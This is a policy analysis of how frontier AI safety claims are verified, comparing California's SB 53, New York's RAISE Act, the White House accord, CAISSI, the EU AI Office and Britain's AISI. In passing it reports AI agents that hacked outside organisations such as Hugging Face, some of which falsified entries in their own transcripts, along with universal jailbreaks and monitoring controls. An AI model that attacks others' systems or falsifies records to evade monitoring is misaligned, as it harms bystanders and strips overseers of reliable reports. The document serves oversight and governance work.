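Another definition in the same policy has drawn less notice but matters more for independence. The policy makes outside review compulsory only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has judged able to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic reworded that threshold too, in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up its research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. Its reason, that the threshold should catch the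 start of runaway acceleration, is plausible. But the company that would undergo the review also defines the main condition that triggers it and judges whether that condition is met. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review without that condition, which is a useful check, but the trust is part of the company's own governance.

Anthropic does not defend this arrangement as permanent. It says in the policy that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Connecticut is trying a modest version of this in a voluntary pilot, where the state sets the safety outcomes and independent experts check whether products meet them.

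### Remedies

In September 2026 leading developers agreed to a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's criticism is sound, although she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from the stricter rules she favours, including accreditation. She also gives a good example of a conflict of interest, in which a firm helps design a developer's controls and then audits them, much as Andersen both advised Enron and checked its accounts.

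#### A clearinghouse

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, help fund them through an industry fee and assign them to audits, so developers could no longer choose their own auditors. The proposal's four main recommendations do not include back-checks or pay for accuracy, though a clearinghouse that oversaw auditors could add both.

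Its main weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse. Plants in Gujarat could not keep their old auditors. A federal body would also expose assessors to political pressure, which is already a concern with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would instead put a pooled fund under an independent non-profit, with input from industry and civil society. That would reduce the political risk, but a non-profit could not compel a developer to pay or to give assessors access.

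#### An inspector of auditors

Brundage wants a "PCAOB-for-AI", which could pay better than the government and still have the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. This would suit a market with many auditors of uneven quality, which the White House accord may produce. The KPMG case suggests such a body would need strict rules about where its staff can work after they leave. It would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers.

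#### Insurers

An insurer loses money if an auditor misses a serious fault, so it has a better reason than the developer to want a strict audit. Kahn reports that insurers could demand audits before covering AI companies or the businesses that depend on their models. The AI Underwriting Company already has a standard for AI agents. Desai describes a joint scheme between the company and the American accountants' professional body. The scheme combines certification under this standard with a conventional audit of controls, and retests the agents every quarter.

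This could work well for common, measurable losses such as leaked data or a failed customer-service agent. It is much less promising for catastrophes, because insurance policies cap what the insurer pays. A disaster with losses a thousand times the cap would cost the insurer no more than one that just reached it. An insurer that writes the standard, sells the policy and helps fund auditing research also has its own conflicts of interest.

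#### Cooling-off periods

After Enron, Congress barred an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer had worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers exclude anyone who has a financial interest in the company or who is related to, in a relationship with or living with someone who works there, but they do not mention past or future jobs.

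A ban on assessing a recent employer would be fairly easy to adopt, because an organisation can give the work to someone else. Brundage, for example, left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years, so a one-year ban would have expired before AVERI's public launch. Stopping assessors from joining a developer they have just examined would be harder. There are so few developers that an assessor could examine all of them and then be barred from working at any of them for a year. Many good candidates would refuse those terms unless someone paid them to wait. Gujarat's experience is also a reason not to rely on time limits alone. Its auditors had to stop auditing a plant after three years, but under the old rules they still reported false readings, because the next plant would also choose and pay them.

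## What do laws and public bodies require, and can they check it?

METR could read Anthropic's survey and OpenAI's transcripts only because the companies agreed. Lawmakers can make such access mandatory. California and the European Union already require developers to assess severe risks and report on them, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises, and Britain has a well-funded institute that tests models with their developers' consent. Unlike drug licensing, all of these regimes let a developer release a frontier model without first convincing anyone outside the company that it is safe.

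### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

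A large developer has to produce four kinds of document:

- A public framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft.
- A public transparency report, no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. It summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report.
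- A confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, which goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
- A report on any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53's confidential summaries are an advance, because a model can do harm inside a company before anyone sells it. But the law sets no level of risk that a model must stay below. A developer could report a serious risk and still release the model if its own framework allowed that. The law also doesn't require an outside assessment. It requires only that the developer describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how much they were involved, if at all.

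The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so the developer writes much of the rule that the state enforces. The developer can also change the framework. A change like the one Anthropic made in May to its biological-weapons threshold is lawful if the developer publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This should deter a company from inventing a test score. It is much less useful against a claim that a risk is "very low", because a prosecutor would struggle to prove the claim false. A developer worried about the law therefore has some reason to keep its conclusions vague, even though a good safety claim needs to be specific.

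#### Who can check

The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and only the Attorney General can sue. SB 53 gives neither a specific right to test a model or inspect a developer's offices. If a developer's account were wrong, the state would probably learn of it from an employee. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation, to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Developers may redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, which would help a later investigation.

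The definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. METR found that some of the agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack qualifies, and the developer is the first to decide whether to report it.

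The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. They may worry more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers had rewritten it to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that has prepared for one law is therefore mostly prepared for the other.

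New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Polk, a law firm, says this office will share enforcement with the Attorney General. Penalties start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

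The new office matters more than the larger fines because it can write rules. If transparency reports lack detail, the office may be able to require more without a new law. Its parent department has long experience examining reluctant companies, but not neural networks. Until the office has staff and rules, nobody can say whether it will check developers' claims or mostly just keep them on record.

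Congress could still override both states. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a draft by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have displaced many state AI laws.

### Federal promises

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up federal testing of AI models for one kind of ability, hacking. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at it, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or pre-release clearance.

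Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training a model on them. But the government also kept the testing procedure secret. CBS News reported that the government completed the voluntary testing framework in August and had not published it by 10 September. De Mooy (2026) had already criticised the secrecy in early August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. A government could publish who tests a model, for how long and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions.

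#### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. It runs to two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
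2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord does not call for a published safety claim. An auditor could truthfully find that a company's monitoring works as designed without judging whether the design is good enough or the remaining risk is acceptable.

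On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to deadlines. Each will form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, because the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The order of the dates is odd, because the deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

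The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His administration has not explained how it will find out whether they do. A large developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit of its controls on catastrophic risk could be breaking California's SB 53 and might face a small penalty, although that law was not written to enforce the accord.

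Still, unlike the state laws, the accord calls for every signatory to have an outside check, and it applies while a model is still in training. The board committee could also be useful, because directors who had received an auditor's written warning would find it hard to plead ignorance after a disaster. Much depends on whether the first auditors get the kind of access METR had, and on whether anyone outside the boardroom reads their findings.

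### CAISSI

The federal government's own testers work at a small Commerce Department centre within NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It cannot require developers to hand over models, so it relies on their agreement to test them.

CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access in its six-day investigation at OpenAI, so 25 investigations on that scale would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for salaries. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because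 nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call.

The centre has also lost two directors. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

In 2025 CAISI published a detailed comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones, which other researchers could read and criticise. It has published no test results since mid-2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its findings about particular AI systems. In July NIST announced a separate programme to grade models with data that developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). That programme measures performance in selected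 areas and does not replace an opinion on whether a developer's safety claim is true.

#### Closer to the White House

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. People who follow the centre interpret this request in two ways.

Critics see a loss of independence. The White House has political reasons to favour American AI companies, and critics fear it could soften or suppress a finding that would embarrass one. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such institutions.

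The centre may instead gain influence. A tiny office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, but one that briefs the White House might get more attention and money. It might also be able to warn someone who can call a chief executive the same day. That could help a good deal, because CAISI has little legal power.

Both readings may be right, since the centre could have more effect on what the president knows and less on what the public does. The reporting line probably did not cause the silence, which seems to have begun months earlier. Some of the work may have become classified after the June order on hacking tests. The best evidence against the critics would be a published CAISSI report that a leading American developer disliked.

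### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft.

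Article 55 is stronger than SB 53 because it requires developers to mitigate risks, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe what they do. Europe's reporting rule also seems broader in practice. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much, and developers carry out the required evaluations themselves.

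#### The Code of Practice

The details are in a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to find its own way to prove compliance.

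The code has the strictest rule on outside assessment of any of these regimes. Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess it for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says a developer may skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

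Both exemptions are sensible, but they could apply so widely that the rule rarely does. Developers release many models that differ only a little from the last one, and repeating everything each time would be wasteful. But the developer makes the comparison first, so the AI Office has to be willing to challenge it. Developers also have some control over the shortage of evaluators, since they can hire away the people who might have done the work.

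If an evaluator is given access, under the code that access should be adequate, which can mean going well beyond sending prompts to include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. This would address several of the objections to ordinary testing, because the evaluator could look for a hidden ability without first having to get past the safeguards. But the code doesn't specify what counts as adequate in a particular case, and the developer still chooses the evaluator.

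#### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its escalating powers.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code |
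| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For Alphabet, a 3% fine would be more than €9 billion, roughly ten thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office's power to evaluate models matters at least as much, because no American regulator can require a test of a frontier model. If the AI Office doubted a developer's claim, it could check it without the developer's permission.

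A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, did not change these powers. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems from companies that also make the underlying model.

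#### What it has done so far

The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough (European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. No other body with legal power has asked a developer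 how much access it gives outside evaluators.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The Commission had not publicly used its power to evaluate a model or imposed a fine under these rules.

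The investigation may face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing, and some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's view that the Act applies seems more natural when a model breaks into someone else's computers. If the courts disagree, Europe's strongest powers won't cover the period before release, when a developer knows least about the model.

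Staffing is a more immediate limit. In July the AI Office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 people, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The current safety staff outnumber the 24 engineers the FAA had for overseeing Boeing, but they must oversee several developers, and AI changes much faster than aircraft. They can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

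The EU also faces political pressure. Soares reports that after the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises are American, so a large fine or a recall could start a trade dispute.

In November, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify information such as evaluation results and how much computing power a company used, according to Uuk. Their complaint is fair for now, because the AI Office can demand evidence but has so far received mostly descriptions.

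### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has no law that requires a developer to make or prove a safety claim about a frontier model. It relies on AISI's voluntary tests. The Associated Press put CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, so it probably has more people who can test a frontier model than the AI Office and CAISSI do.

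Its published work is correspondingly strong. By December 2025, when it released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 models and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it examined. Its 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and several Claude models were equally thorough, and it was open about the tests' limits. A developer can't dismiss this evidence as coming from people who don't understand the technology.

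However, a developer can decline to take part. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept a new Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing in 2026, and AISI could not prevent this. AISI also could not verify OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards. If AISI concluded that a model was dangerous, it could tell the developer, the government and perhaps the public, but it could not delay the release.

Developers have had reasons to cooperate anyway. AISI finds faults that their own staff miss, and its approval is credible because it has been willing to publish negative findings. Like METR, though, it depends on developers for future access.

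### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would give the federal government the powers CAISSI lacks, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Transformer compares the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

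The proposals differ in when evaluators get access and what they can see. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a developer could not decline the test, as it can under the June executive order. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine logs and internal safeguards as well as finished models. Such evaluators might have noticed the gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers much sooner. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

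Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations and blocking, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators might establish what a model can do but have little agreed basis for calling it too dangerous.

### How the regimes score

The table rates the regimes in force or agreed by early December 2026 as good, partial or poor on each of the six tests of adequacy. The scores cover only how well each regime can judge a developer's safety claim about a frontier model, though the regimes also have other purposes. SB 53, for example, is better at creating a public record than at checking it. New York's scores are for the law as written, because enforcement has not begun. The AI Office scores well for powers it has hardly used, and those scores would fall if the office were reluctant to use them for a year.

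| Regime | Competence | Access to information | Independence | Sound method | Authority to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Poor: creates no technical body to judge reports | Partial: receives reports, but has no specific right to test models | Good: developers neither choose nor pay the officials | Poor: developers set their own thresholds and tests | Partial: can seek fines of up to $1 million, but cannot stop a release | Partial: reports arrive by release, but lawsuits take much longer |
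| New York's RAISE Act | Partial: a dedicated office, still to prove itself | Partial: similar reports, with faster notice of incidents | Good: a state regulator enforces it | Partial: same self-set tests, but the office can write rules | Partial: larger fines, but no power to approve releases | Partial: 72-hour incident reports, starting in 2027 |
| White House accord | Poor: sets no qualifications for auditors | Partial: auditors should examine internal controls, on unstated terms | Poor: each developer hires its own auditor | Poor: no common standard for the audits | Poor: no penalties | Partial: auditors due within three months, but no date for findings |
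| CAISSI | Partial: a specialist body with little money and no permanent head | Partial: only what developers agree to provide | Partial: public money, but informal reporting to the White House | Partial: can run its own tests, but outsiders can no longer examine them | Poor: cannot compel access or block a model | Partial: can test before release, but the public sees no results |
| EU AI Act and AI Office | Partial: 38 safety staff and 60 outside experts for many developers | Good: can demand documents and access to models | Good: developers have no hold over it, though Washington may | Partial: can run evaluations, but still relies on developers' own | Good: can impose large fines and order a recall | Poor: still gathering facts in November about incidents in the summer |
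| UK AI Security Institute | Good: over 100 technical staff and a strong record of tests | Partial: needs the developer's consent | Partial: public money, but needs developers' goodwill | Good: attacks models itself and reports the limits of its tests | Poor: can only advise and publish | Partial: often tests before release, but not always the final version |

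## Should developers have to prove safety before release?

Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because the law required Merrell to show that the drug was safe. Developers of frontier AI have no such duty and may release a model unless someone with the power to stop them finds a reason to do so.

The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and evidence about frontier AI usually is. METR, for example, agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk through automated research, but judged that Anthropic's report did not establish it. Requiring Anthropic to prove its claim with that report would have kept the model off the market, while requiring the government to prove danger would have allowed the sale, which did go ahead. METR's conclusion suggests that the sale was the right result, but the second rule would also have allowed the sale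 of a dangerous model with an equally weak report.

A regulator can err by approving a harmful system or by blocking a useful one. Unless the tests improve, a rule that makes one error rarer usually makes the other more common. The first error is also easier to notice. A patient injured by an approved drug can testify before Congress, while a patient who dies waiting for an unapproved one may never learn that it would have helped. Critics of the FDA have long argued that this makes its officials too cautious. AI developers have the opposite incentive, because they lose sales as soon as they withhold a model, while other people suffer much of the harm if they release a dangerous one.

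### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can change a new technology easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to reverse and looking hard for mistakes early, when correcting them is less expensive.

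The dilemma is milder for an AI model that a developer runs on its own computers, because the developer can switch it off faster than any carmaker could recall every car. In July 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described how Anthropic's Claude Fable had returned with new guardrails after weeks unavailable over safety concerns. But switching a model off does not undo the harm it has done, and it causes more disruption as hospitals and businesses come to rely on the model. If a developer has published the model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies.

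### When is a test worth the delay?

A simple rule compares the cost of testing every model with the harm that testing prevents. Testing pays when

p × s × L > D

where p is the share of models that are bad, s is the share of bad models that the test catches, L is the loss from releasing a bad one, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose that a delay costs $0.5 billion, a bad release costs $100 billion and the test catches half of bad models. Testing then pays when p is more than 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 1 in 100.

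| Situation | Loss from a bad release | Bad models caught | Testing pays if more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100 billion | 50% | 1 in 100 are bad |
| Weak test | $100 billion | 5% | 1 in 10 are bad |
| Harm that people can soon reverse | $10 billion | 50% | 1 in 10 are bad |
| Harm that nobody can reverse | $10 trillion | 50% | 1 in 10,000 are bad |
| Irreversible harm and a weak test | $10 trillion | 5% | 1 in 1,000 are bad |

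These figures are invented, but they show that even a weak test can be worthwhile if the harm is irreversible. The rule is less useful when L is the value of everyone's future, because almost any delay then seems justified, and the rule cannot help anyone choose between a month of testing and a ten-year ban. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if patients die waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to find.

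The rule so far ignores false alarms. Suppose the test in the starting example also blocks 10% of good models, and each of these false alarms costs $5 billion. Testing then pays only if at least about 1 in 50 models is bad.

The hardest number to estimate is p, because nobody has a reliable record of how often frontier models are bad in this sense. People who disagree about prior approval often disagree about p, and arithmetic can't resolve that disagreement.

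A developer that paid for the whole delay but only $5 billion of the damage would benefit from testing only if more than 1 in 5 models were bad. A rational developer could therefore test far too little for everyone else's good.

### The case for approval before release

Drug regulation makes companies produce evidence that they might otherwise never collect. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI's opacity and unreliability may persist partly because developers can sell their systems without such evidence. Losing access to a market is also a much stronger threat than a fine, which a rich company can budget for. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the government fined Clark Stanley $20 after federal chemists tested his snake oil in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil.

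Licences are already common in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted by the AI Now Institute, suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported prior approval for certain AI systems, but the poll predates ChatGPT and so is weak evidence of opinion today.

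Some developers now want binding rules too. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, with power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to test for specified catastrophic risks and show how they had reduced them. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm", which seems to put some of the burden back on the government. A law based on these proposals would have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

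#### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He proposes legislation instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

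- Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
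- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors that in turn build better ones. The wait would also give assessors time to work. METR could have completed either of its reviews of Opus 4.6 within 90 days.

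Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would have been too short for both reviews. During those two weeks, it may still use the new model for safety and security work. It also postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the postponement helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is good evidence that delay can be productive, at least for security.

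David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has asked why companies need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't need it, as Anthropic's own delay shows, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone is about what one would expect if competition limits how long a company will wait voluntarily.

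### Why drug-style approval may fit AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and his co-author Ezell give several reasons in *An FDA for AI?* why approval regulation, "simplistically applied", would suit frontier AI poorly. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out some minimum of experiments, and the government's licence depends at least partly on the results.

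One reason is that the regulated product is hard to define. Unlike a drug, a frontier model has no fixed form, because its developer and customers keep changing it. Requiring approval for every change would make improvements very slow, including fixes to safeguards, but if no changes needed approval, the model on sale might soon have little in common with the approved one. Amodei's plan partly avoids this by attaching duties to events, such as the start of training, but someone would still have to decide which later changes required a new assessment. Aviation has the Changed Product Rule for making such decisions, yet Boeing's expansion of MCAS escaped proper review.

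Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the probabilities or perhaps even the possible outcomes. Researchers can count heart attacks in a drug trial, but they can't run a trial to measure how often people permanently lose control of an AI. Supporters of approval can reply that such ignorance is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, as it was with thalidomide.

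That is a good reply on who should have the burden of proof, but it doesn't settle how much they should have to prove. If a regulator demanded proof that the yearly risk of disaster was below one in ten million, the rule would amount to a ban because no developer could supply it, whereas accepting a survey of 16 employees would make the rule a formality. A workable standard would have to require things assessors can check, for example that a model still fails a dangerous task after they have trained it on that task, or that the safeguards survive a specified amount of expert attack. A model that met such a standard could still be dangerous in a way nobody had tested.

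An AI model can also harm people who never chose to use it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, whereas a drug mostly affects the patient who takes it. A trial with a few thousand users might not reveal what happens when millions of copies interact. But bystanders cannot consent to the risk or read a warning label, which is a reason for more control before release. Governments similarly license nuclear reactors largely to protect people who live nearby.

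The Cato Institute objects to how governments use this power. It noted that the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI to delay ChatGPT-5.6, and that outsiders did not know what had made that model or Claude Fable too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. This is a strong argument against secret, informal approval, because developers cannot meet a standard they have not seen. Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would address much of the objection, though officials could still be too cautious.

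### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry controls its regulator or shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan an obvious case, because approval has "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small companies cannot. If approval cost $20 million, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on approval, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Sacks also thought the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

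David Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He has a point, because a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does for most of the duties in SB 53. Amodei's plan covers only developers near the frontier, and Anthropic's June framework used revenue and spending to help identify the largest developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Broader exemptions would leave more of these models uncovered.

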